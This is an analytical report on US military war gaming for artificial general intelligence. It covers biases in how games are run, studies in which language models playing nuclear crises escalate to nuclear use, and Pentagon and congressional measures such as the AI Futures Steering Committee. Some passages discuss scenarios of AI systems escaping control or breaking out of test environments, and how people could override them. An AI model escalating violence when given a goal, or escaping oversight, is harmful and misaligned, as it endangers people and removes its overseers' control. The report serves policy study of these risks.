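These figures are also too generous, because the groups in a think tank's exercise aren't independent. They hear the same briefing, often from the same facilitator, and many of the players know each other. If four groups provide only as much information as two independent ones, the lower bound falls to 22 per cent. The players aren't a random sample either. Organisers invite people they can reach, and those who accept are presumably interested in the subject. No formula can correct for this selection without information about the people who declined.

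Unanimity is still some evidence, particularly when the groups are unlike one another, as they were in Robot Insurgency. But the case for a capability should depend mainly on the players' reasons for wanting it, which a planner can examine directly.

### How organisers can steer a game by accident

#### Players and scenario

A war game's findings depend first on who plays, because AI researchers and logistics officers will notice different dangers. An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing who played, as RAND did for Robot Insurgency, and by reporting officials' comments separately from analysts'.

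A scenario can also push players towards an answer, as the pandemic in RAND's Viral Uplift did. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) proposes a check for AI tests that would work equally well for games. Before anyone plays, the designers should show that a different outcome is reachable. A game meant to find out whether officials would shut down a data centre should include a version in which leaving it running turns out well, because otherwise the result mostly reflects the designers' own opinion.

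#### Umpires and facilitators

Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of war games for the Military Operations Research Society, argues that adjudicators, or umpires, are the dominant players in a game, although organisers treat them as impartial. Adjudicators decide what each move achieves, and therefore what everyone else has to react to. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin proposes analysing their behaviour in the same way as the players'.

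People have argued for two centuries about how much freedom to give umpires. The Prussian war games of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Current handbooks include both methods. Fixed rules limit an umpire's bias but work badly when a player makes a move that nobody expected, which is a serious drawback in a game about AGI.

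Epstein used AI systems as umpires to measure how much the method can matter. In his test, a player states the odds that an action will succeed, the umpire turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the result. If a player claims odds of 70 per cent, for example, the rulebook might require a roll of 7 or more, but an umpire who thinks the player is too optimistic might require a 10. The same action with a roll of 8 would then succeed under the rulebook's target and fail under the umpire's.

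He applied different methods to the same 378 actions from nine games, with the same die rolls. Running the same AI umpire a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it could set the number freely. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes. Most of these reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8, which understates how often the panel and the rulebook disagreed.

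One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with most of the AI umpires. Epstein's paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it tests an exercise from his own organisation, the Long Game Project. His umpires were AI systems judging scripted players, so the percentages may not apply to human umpires in a live game. The general lesson probably applies, since people also give different rulings on different days.

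Two simple habits would help. Several umpires can estimate the odds separately, reveal their estimates together and use the median, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others. They can also write down the assumptions behind each ruling. *Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 Center for Naval Analyses study, recommended writing down assumptions because umpires who lose track of them let events happen that break the game's own rules.

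The facilitator of a guided discussion can influence its outcome, much as dice do in other war games. In RAND's format, the facilitator chooses who speaks next and decides when the group has agreed. A facilitator who has run the scenario three times knows which topics led to a good discussion and may unintentionally steer the fourth group back to them. The groups would then agree with one another partly because they had the same facilitator.

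#### Notes, missing runs and sponsors

The findings also depend on whoever condenses two hours of argument into a page and decides what half-finished remarks meant. The risk of misinterpretation is larger when the notetaker also records what players implied, as RAND's notetakers do. A second person could classify the same transcript without seeing the first person's classifications, and the organisers could report how often the two agreed.

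Unpublished runs can distort the record even if every published report is honest. Suppose half of all groups would ask for a certain capability. The chance that four out of four ask for it is about 6 per cent. But if an organiser runs ten scenarios with four groups each, the chance that at least one scenario produces a unanimous request is about 48 per cent. A reader who sees only that scenario will greatly overrate the evidence. There is no sign that RAND has published selectively in this way, and it has published how many times it ran several of its scenarios. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering trials before they start. Think tanks could register unclassified games, although the Pentagon would have trouble doing the same for secret ones.

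A sponsor can influence a game by choosing its question and by deciding who sees the report. Downes-Martin's working group suggested that the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". By that standard, a polished game with senior players and a favourable result can do more harm than an obviously crude one, because officials are more likely to believe it.

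### When language models are the players

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seem to offer a way around the problem of small samples. They can play hundreds of games in hours, and a researcher can change one sentence of their instructions and run the games again. Several groups have tried this, mostly to test whether the models would escalate a crisis.

#### The experiments of 2024

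*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

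All five models escalated at times, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. The countries tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that their instructions to the models had probably affected the results. For example, the instructions gave some countries the goal of changing the world order, so even the peaceful scenario contained a reason for conflict.

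In the second half of the Stanford experiment on Taiwan, Lamparth and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams of six people playing the same game as the human experts. They then compared how often the simulated and real teams chose each of 21 actions. The more capable models resembled the experts less, with GPT-3.5 matching them on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

In the simulated discussions, the players agreed so readily that the researchers described a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what they did. This is a severe problem for anyone who wants to replace human players with models, because the differences between people are much of what a game is supposed to reveal.

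All these models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history. The Stanford study's design is still good because it compared the models with human players.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

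According to Payne, 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. The press eagerly repeated this figure, but it may be slightly too high, because it seems to count every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are only threats. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a less extreme action, which the game then escalated at random to simulate an accident.

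No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most peaceful action any model chose was a return to the original positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and used or threatened nuclear weapons at a much higher level. Payne concluded that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He also acknowledged that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

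The rules and instructions deserve as much attention as the results. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in escalation was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Threats to destroy cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to make such threats had a reason to use one. The game could not end in compromise. The models didn't see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them.

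Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A human player who launched a strike after reading that would be following the briefing. Payne's game would have trouble passing Epstein's check, because a model that preferred a negotiated peace could not win that way.

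#### The Livermore runs

League and Dawson got very different results in September 2026. They also put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, but let the players set their own goals and describe their moves in their own words. The crisis ended without war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. They then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

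League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the models, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, as they say. It is still useful because a single instruction made the difference.

Other games have also ended in something other than nuclear war. According to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, AI models' use of nuclear weapons was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

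### Does the escalation come from the model, the prompt or the rules?

Researchers offer different explanations. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments deliberately exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data. League and Dawson suspect the structure of the games, especially the goals that designers give the players. Payne emphasises differences between the models, which he thinks may come partly from how companies train them to be helpful and harmless.

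The best evidence comes from cases where one thing changed and the rest stayed nearly the same. For example, Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and counted how often each model attacked civilian targets.

| Experiment | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, alliance scenario | The models playing | GPT-5.2 against itself never went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns; Claude against Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 |
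| Drinkall | The model playing | Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation; Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 |
| Lamparth and colleagues | The president's priorities, added to the briefing | GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese boats more often, although one priority was to avoid escalation |
| League and Dawson | A goal for one side | Nuclear use, after two versions without any |

The choice of model matters, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. The prompt matters too. In the Taiwan game, avoiding escalation was the third priority, after protecting American lives and the ships, and GPT-3.5 apparently gave more weight to the first two. Nobody has tested the effect of the rules separately, but rewarding escalation with territory probably affects how models play when they are shown the score.

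The 95 per cent figure describes three models in one demanding game, so it doesn't measure how often AI would use nuclear weapons in general. The game's goals and rules probably explain much of the high figure, while differences between the models explain why some turned to nuclear weapons sooner than others.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would help settle the matter. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario and vary two things separately: whether the players receive a goal, and whether they choose from a menu or write their own moves. A few hundred runs would cover the four combinations. If escalation appears only when the players have a goal, the earlier studies mainly measured the effect of the instructions. If it appears in all four combinations, the model itself becomes the more likely cause. The experiment would cost very little compared with a human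 game of the same size, but nobody had published one before the argument started.

Unlike human players, copies of a model all have the same biases, so even a thousand runs would measure that model precisely but give no information about any other player. Models also sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the current state of the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

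### What this means for military use

The armed forces are already trying out language models for planning. Drinkall describes a programme called Thunderforge. The Pentagon awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Language models were to draft operations plans and automatically play through possible courses of action, first for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. People would oversee the results.

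League and Dawson's result should worry military users. If models escalate mainly when somebody gives them a goal, they may escalate in military use, because a military order always contains a goal and often a deadline. For example, a staff officer might ask a model how to defeat a blockade by Friday. A model's restraint when it has no particular objective is weak evidence of the advice that officer would get.

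A sensible test would therefore use the same model, instructions and kinds of order that the command intends to use, and would be repeated whenever the company updates the model. Public research has offered little help so far. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research papers and found 12 that directly addressed how to evaluate AI for foreign policy. Outsiders can't tell whether the military has done better work in secret.

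Some uses of language models carry much less risk. Panda and Reddie recommend the models for writing scenario material, suggesting how an adversary might respond, and searching hundreds of pages of notes after a game. A bad suggestion does limited harm when a human player can reject it.

Using AI to play the adversary is harder to judge. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise on a conflict between NATO and Russia in the Arctic. The exercise tested whether an AI adversary could pursue consistent goals over several turns and behave in ways experts would find realistic. Expert approval is a reasonable way to catch nonsense, but it favours an AI that does what experts expect, and a good adversary should sometimes surprise them.

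The Marine Corps will soon try an AI adversary on a larger scale in its Mindgame Tournament, announced in October 2026. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play online against an AI in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that Marine Corps University will run the tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The Corps described it as a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, into war gaming.

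The findings about language models mostly don't apply to Mindgame's adversary. The company Strategy Robot built it with game-theory techniques, so it calculates and compares possible moves instead of generating text. The tournament uses a language model only in a review tool, where players can discuss their games and look for mistakes.

Mindgame suits this kind of AI because the simulation has fixed rules. If the AI beats most of its human opponents, that will be good evidence that it plays the simulation better than they do. Winning won't show that the AI fights as China would, or that its tactics would work at sea, since a strong player may have found a weakness in the software. It also won't show how officials would handle AGI, because the AI is the opponent in an ordinary battle, not the cause of the crisis.

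The players will be volunteers who get prizes for winning, so they may be better at computer games and more willing to take risks than the average officer. The Marine Corps could learn more by having some of them play the same battles against one another. If the human opponents found the same winning tricks as the AI, the tricks would probably be exploiting quirks in the software. If only the AI found them, its games would be worth studying closely.

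## What has the Pentagon itself prepared for AGI?

The clearest public instruction to prepare for AGI came from Congress. Section 1535 of the annual defence law, the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Three months later, there was no public sign that the committee existed. The department's own AI strategy, issued in January 2026, focuses mainly on adopting AI quickly.

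### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee would have studied where the technology was heading, how far adversaries had progressed, how the Pentagon should adopt AGI and how to defend against an enemy that had it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes nearly the same definition from an earlier version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so Rounds's text evidently went into that bill.

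The House version of the NDAA included an initiative to study what AI means for national security, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The leaders of the two chambers' armed services committees negotiated a joint text without a conference committee and released it in early December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It became law on 18 December 2025.

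The negotiators removed AGI from the committee's name, although a DefenseScoop headline at the time, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, still included the term. They also removed the definition. Rounds had wanted the committee to consider paying for AGI through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees, but the law doesn't mention them.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), covers risk in more detail than Rounds's bill, which mentioned "ethical and policy guardrails" in a single line. The law requires a policy for reducing the risks of advanced AI and an assessment of whether people could override such AI. It also requires the committee to meet at least every three months.

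Dropping the definition was probably sensible because the committee can start work without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. The law instead calls for a policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but it is unclear what date "existing" refers to. If Congress meant December 2025, the policy may already cover some models released since then. If it meant the date of each committee meeting, the policy will always be about the next generation. Under either reading, military commanders have no observable trigger for action.

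#### Did an advocacy group shape the law?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has published a list of AI provisions in the law that describes its own part in each. ARI claims it "helped ensure this provision survived conference" in its entry on section 1533, which creates a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. For section 1535, it claims to have "helped shape both House and Senate versions" and says the final text drew on section 1626 of the Senate's version and section 235 of the House's.

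The claim about section 1535 is plausible but hard to check, because ARI doesn't identify any wording it supplied or any member of Congress who used it. The additions about risk and human override are the kind of provisions ARI supports, but others wanted them too. The earlier National Security Commission on AI published its draft legislation, so anyone could compare it with the law that followed. A dated draft from ARI would allow the same comparison.

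RAND's Jim Mitre may also have helped to interest senators in AGI. He presented RAND's five AGI problems to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee four months before Rounds introduced his bill, which went to the same committee. But the bill doesn't simply follow RAND's list. It deals mostly with adversaries and with adopting AGI, and it doesn't mention two of the five problems, amateurs making weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape control.

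### The committee's members and tasks

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, and four under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research and engineering, intelligence, and finance. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the department's central AI office, is also a member.

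The law guarantees places on the committee mainly to people who buy technology, develop it or run the services. It does not guarantee one to the Under Secretary for Policy, whose staff writes the guidance for contingency plans. Nor does it guarantee places to the director of CAPE, the office that assesses the cost of forces, or to the combatant commanders, who write the war plans. The Secretary can add anyone he likes, and the Vice Chairman can presumably speak for the Joint Staff. But if the planners are left out, the committee could produce a good forecast that no planning office feels bound to use.

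Congress gave the committee six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and for reducing its risks.
2. Forecast, over several time horizons, the technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents, new chips and the infrastructure they would need.
3. Assess how adversaries might use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks could affect future commanders.
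5. Develop a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with guardrails, an estimate of the money and people required, and measurable goals for budgeting.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop options for defending against it.

The sixth task is the closest to contingency planning, though options are several steps short of a plan a commander could carry out. The fifth is the most likely to affect a budget. None of the six requires a war game or a playbook. They address loss of control only indirectly, through the guardrails and people's ability to override the AI. Even those provisions require human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

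The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. He must publish the unclassified part, but the law sets no date for this. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the legal research group LawAI, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. If the committee first met on 1 April 2026 and then every three months, it would meet only four times before its report was due, and a later start would leave three meetings or fewer. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write an acceptable report and put off the difficult disagreements.

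Some delegation is unavoidable and even desirable, because the vice chief of an armed service is not the right person to forecast progress in microelectronics. But subordinates can't settle disagreements between the services about money or authority. Basumallik and colleagues credit earlier committees like this one with spurring the department to act on software and autonomous systems.

They are just as concerned about the eleven months between the report and the end of the committee. The committee could use that time to put its findings into practice, but the law requires only the quarterly meetings.

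### Has the committee met?

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. They don't consider this alarming, because the law doesn't require the department to announce either event. Congress did require a briefing on the model-assessment team in section 1533 within 30 days of each main milestone, including the team's creation. If section 1535 had a similar clause, Congress would have learned by the start of May whether the committee existed.

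On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and asked for a staff-level briefing on the committee within 60 days, or by 2 May (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, mention the request but not whether the briefing took place. It may have, since congressional staff often receive briefings without public notice.

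Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, all of them about China:

- how advanced Chinese AI is, and who matters most in developing it
- what Chinese scientists and officials believe about AGI
- whether AI could speed up its own development enough to give one side a lasting lead
- how secure the leading Chinese developers are
- how China might sabotage American AI development
- how to detect secret AI projects, for instance from their power use or purchases of chips

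These are good questions. The think tanks' scenarios differ most sharply in their assumptions about a lasting lead, and answers to the final question would also help show whether any agreement with China could be verified. But a committee that followed this list closely would spend its few meetings on intelligence about China, leaving little time to consider an accident in an American laboratory or what the Pentagon should do if its own systems stopped following orders.

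Two members of the committee gave evidence to Congress in May, after the deadline for setting up the committee. On 14 May, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, sent a House subcommittee a seven-page account of his office's work. In that account, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) mentioned neither the committee nor AGI.

Five days later Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Nobody mentioned the committee or AGI in the spoken part of that hearing either, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). The senators and witnesses talked about drones, laboratory buildings, chip sales to China and the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

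They did discuss the dangers of more capable AI. Michael called Anthropic's Mythos "the first cyber weapon model" and expected its competitors to have their own within the year. Next year, he said, "we will be worrying about bio and chem models". He hoped that the administration and Congress would discuss how to govern the release of such systems. The dangers he described are close to the third of RAND's five problems, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, so senior officials are clearly thinking about some of the risks in AGI scenarios, even if they don't always use the term.

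At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, the chair, followed up on a biotechnology office that the previous year's NDAA had created. She asked how the department would stop it from becoming "just an organizational chart entry". Michael replied that the office had a leader who reported to the Deputy Secretary, and that the department had shared a draft of the office's charter with congressional staff. If a senator had asked the same question about the AI committee, the public would probably know whether it existed.

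### A strategy that puts speed first

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after section 1535 became law, Hegseth sent the Department of War's (2026) new AI strategy to senior leaders and the combatant commanders. According to Kraus, it aims to make the military an "AI-first" force and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Basumallik and colleagues quote a shorter summary from the memo, "speed wins". The strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board to remove obstacles to adoption.

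The most important sentence for AGI is Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is probably right about a program that drafts supply reports, because a bad draft does little harm and someone can correct it. But the more an AI with the wrong goals can do unsupervised, the more harm it can cause. Applying the same judgement to a system that runs cyber operations or designs its own successor could be disastrous, and Hegseth's sentence makes no exception for either.

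Stanley defends speed by citing results from the war against Iran. He told Congress that AI systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These are the department's own figures, and they don't show how many of the targets were correct. But they help to explain why commanders want more AI soon, and why it is hard to win support for a warning about future systems.

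#### Ender's Foundry and the other projects

The strategy is organised around seven "pacesetting projects", meant to get AI into use faster than the normal purchasing system allows. Ender's Foundry is the project closest to war gaming. Stanley describes it as an advanced simulation environment that uses data from live exercises to improve how people and machines work together and to invent new tactics. His office is working on it with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

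A simulator of this kind could show that a drone swarm wins more often when it attacks from two directions. It is much less suited to finding out who has the authority to shut down an American company's data centre, which is a legal and political question. The department could perhaps use Ender's Foundry to rehearse a failure of its own AI, for example by having part of the swarm ignore its orders, but Stanley doesn't list that among its purposes.

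Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. By Stanley's count, it had more than 1.2 million users in May and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Most of these agents presumably do office work and pose no great danger. But with so many in use, the department has reason to work out how to find and stop a group that misbehaves, even if it doesn't believe in AGI.

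Some of the department's other work would help in an AGI crisis, though it has different aims. Stanley described plans for an "AI Arsenal" with three sizes of computing centre. The largest, of 100 megawatts or more, would train models on classified data at bases in the United States. The smallest, of up to one megawatt, would travel with the forces and be easy to replace. Spreading out computing power, which is also part of RAND's Rideout strategy, makes it harder to destroy. But a powerful model trained on military secrets at one of the large centres would be extremely attractive to thieves.

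#### The checks that Congress added

Kraus thinks the more cautious parts of the NDAA arguably diverge from the department's approach, and that the department may carry them out with less attention to safety than the wording suggests. Section 1533 is a good test of this. The team it creates has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems, and companies will release several generations of models in that time.

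The definition of a major system also leaves a gap. Basumallik and colleagues note that it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those used purely for research and testing. These limits make sense for ordinary software, but an early version of something like AGI might have only fifty users in one secure building, and it would then avoid the assessment required for a widely used office chatbot.

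### The White House task force

Michael also handles incident reporting on the White House task force of October 2026. This could be useful for planners because a report that an AI system has broken out of its test environment, for example, could trigger a contingency plan. Such a report only helps if a plan exists and the people who would carry it out see the report in time.

There are good reasons to choose Michael. He has a seat on the steering committee by law, and he told senators that the Chief Digital and AI Office and DARPA are now under his leadership. If the committee is meeting, he could tell it directly about the incidents that matter. But his main job is to deliver new technology quickly, and an official who promotes AI in the armed forces may not be the best judge of how seriously to take its failures, especially failures of systems his own offices introduced. Someone else in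 the task force could also review the reports, which would reduce this problem with little extra effort.

A White House body can also bring in departments that the Pentagon doesn't control. Players in RAND's exercises repeatedly faced questions about companies, police and the power supply, which the steering committee can't settle alone.

### What Congress might require next

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could add to these duties. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 15 June. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Either provision could change or disappear in negotiations, as parts of Rounds's bill did.

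The most ambitious proposal is an amendment by Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The initiative would run classified and unclassified war games about AGI, write plans for responding to the crises in those games, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers and staff. The response plans would have to explain how the department would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

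| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 | Harrigan's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would do the work | AGI Steering Committee | AI Futures Steering Committee | Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| Definition of AGI | Human-level across most cognitive tasks | None | Expert-level across many domains |
| War games | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Crisis response plans | Not required | Not required | Required |
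| Contingency plans | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A plan for updating them, within a year |
| Money set aside | None | None | None |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | None |

Harrigan's amendment is much closer than section 1535 to what think tanks have asked for. It would even connect the war games to the combatant commands' plans, a connection that is usually missing. It strongly resembles RAND's recommendations, although it doesn't name a source.

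The amendment requires too much. The same office would also have to monitor China's AI programmes, design AI training for every general and admiral, set up staff exchanges with AI companies, and assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secret, centralised project. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, but the amendment provides no money to hire them. A version limited to the war games, the response plans and the link to contingency planning would be easier to carry out and easier for Congress to check.

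### Which playbooks are public?

Section 1535, Stanley's statement and the May hearing contain no playbook for the sort of AGI crisis that Predd wants the government to plan for. For each of the main emergencies in the think tanks' scenarios, they and the related laws offer something more limited:

- **Theft of a leading model.** Section 1513 of the same NDAA requires a security framework for the Pentagon's AI contractors, and section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign states. Both are about preventing a theft. Neither is a plan for finding and disabling the stolen copies.
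- **An AI system that escapes control.** The steering committee has to consider how people could override AI in the department's own networks. That wouldn't help much with a system that escaped from a private company and spread abroad.
- **A rival's AI attacking military networks.** The committee's sixth task covers this directly. The options it develops could form the basis of a playbook, but the useful details may well be in the classified annex.
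- **Working with AI companies in an emergency.** Harrigan's amendment would require a plan for this. Section 1535 doesn't mention it.

The Pentagon may have done much more in secret. Commanders have good reason to classify contingency plans, and Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned at the May hearing that senators had recently received a classified briefing on the AI race with China. The briefing shows that some of the discussion is secret, though not that a plan exists. A relevant plan also might not mention AGI. Cyber Command could already have a plan for a very fast, automated attack on military networks, and much of it would work just as well against an AI acting on its own.

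The Pentagon can keep plans for its own networks secret. Other plans depend on an AI company handing over technical details within hours, or on a data centre's owner cutting the power. Those won't work unless the department shows the company or owner their part before a crisis begins, and preferably has them practise it.

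## Do too few think tanks and donors set the agenda?

Some of the donors who paid for RAND's AGI exercises also pay to train people for technology jobs in Congress and federal agencies, including the Department of Defense. Critics say this lets a few rich people decide which dangers the government worries about. Others worry more about money from weapons makers, or believe think tanks have picked the wrong dangers, whoever pays them. These complaints often appear together, but each needs its own evidence because any one of them could be right without the others.

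### Who paid for the AGI exercises?

In their report on RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Predd and colleagues write that RAND paid for the work with operating income and gifts, including gifts that eight donors made or recommended: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse.

The support is narrower than the list of eight names suggests. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both give away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Founders Pledge and Longview mainly advise other people on where to give. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. So an exercise about AI agents escaping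 control was supported by people who already feared something similar.

RAND paid for its other exercises differently. For Societal Warfare, it lists operating income, unrestricted gifts and payouts from its investment fund as funding sources. It funded the game Tsunami with operating income and gifts from philanthropic supporters, whom RAND's summary does not name. RAND's managers decide how to spend unrestricted gifts, so a donor can't easily use one to steer a project, but it is also hard for readers to find out who gave the money.

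Open Philanthropy made three gifts to RAND, totalling $18.5 million, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Matheny chose to use it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024.

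That is small for RAND, which received more than $1.4 billion from the US government between 2019 and 2023, or about $280 million a year. RAND could easily survive without Open Philanthropy's money, but its AGI work might end. If no Pentagon office has commissioned any of RAND's AGI games, gifts and RAND's own income have to pay for all of them. The most useful figure RAND could publish is how much of its AGI work depends on a few donors, which outsiders can't tell because the funding statements don't give amounts.

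RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. This may well be true, but it doesn't cover the choice of subject. To see why that matters, suppose 100 defence analysts could write about AI, and 20 of them think loss of control is the main danger. A donor who agrees pays ten of those 20 to write reports, and nobody pays the other 80 to write about AI. A planner who seeks advice then finds ten reports with the same conclusion. No analyst has changed their mind or written anything false, yet the planner would think the experts were unanimous when 80 per cent of them disagree.

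Actual funding is less lopsided than in the example, because Eric Schmidt, defence companies and the government also pay for work on AI. But the example shows how donors can affect what planners hear without changing any findings.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the investigation for Fortune, described the funding as covert influence by a group with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

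The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The case for Horizon, as given in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, is that policymakers had failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy and were likely to struggle with the next technologies too.

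Open Philanthropy published its grant of $2,869,940 for the programme's first class, in 2022, and a description of the jobs, so "covert" is too strong. Still, few voters would think to check a foundation's website to see who paid their senator's AI adviser. The job description gave offices within the Department of Defense as an example. According to Open Philanthropy, fellows in the executive branch would do research, write and edit policy documents, and brief leaders. Junior staff in these jobs can matter a good deal, since busy officials often work from what their staff have written.

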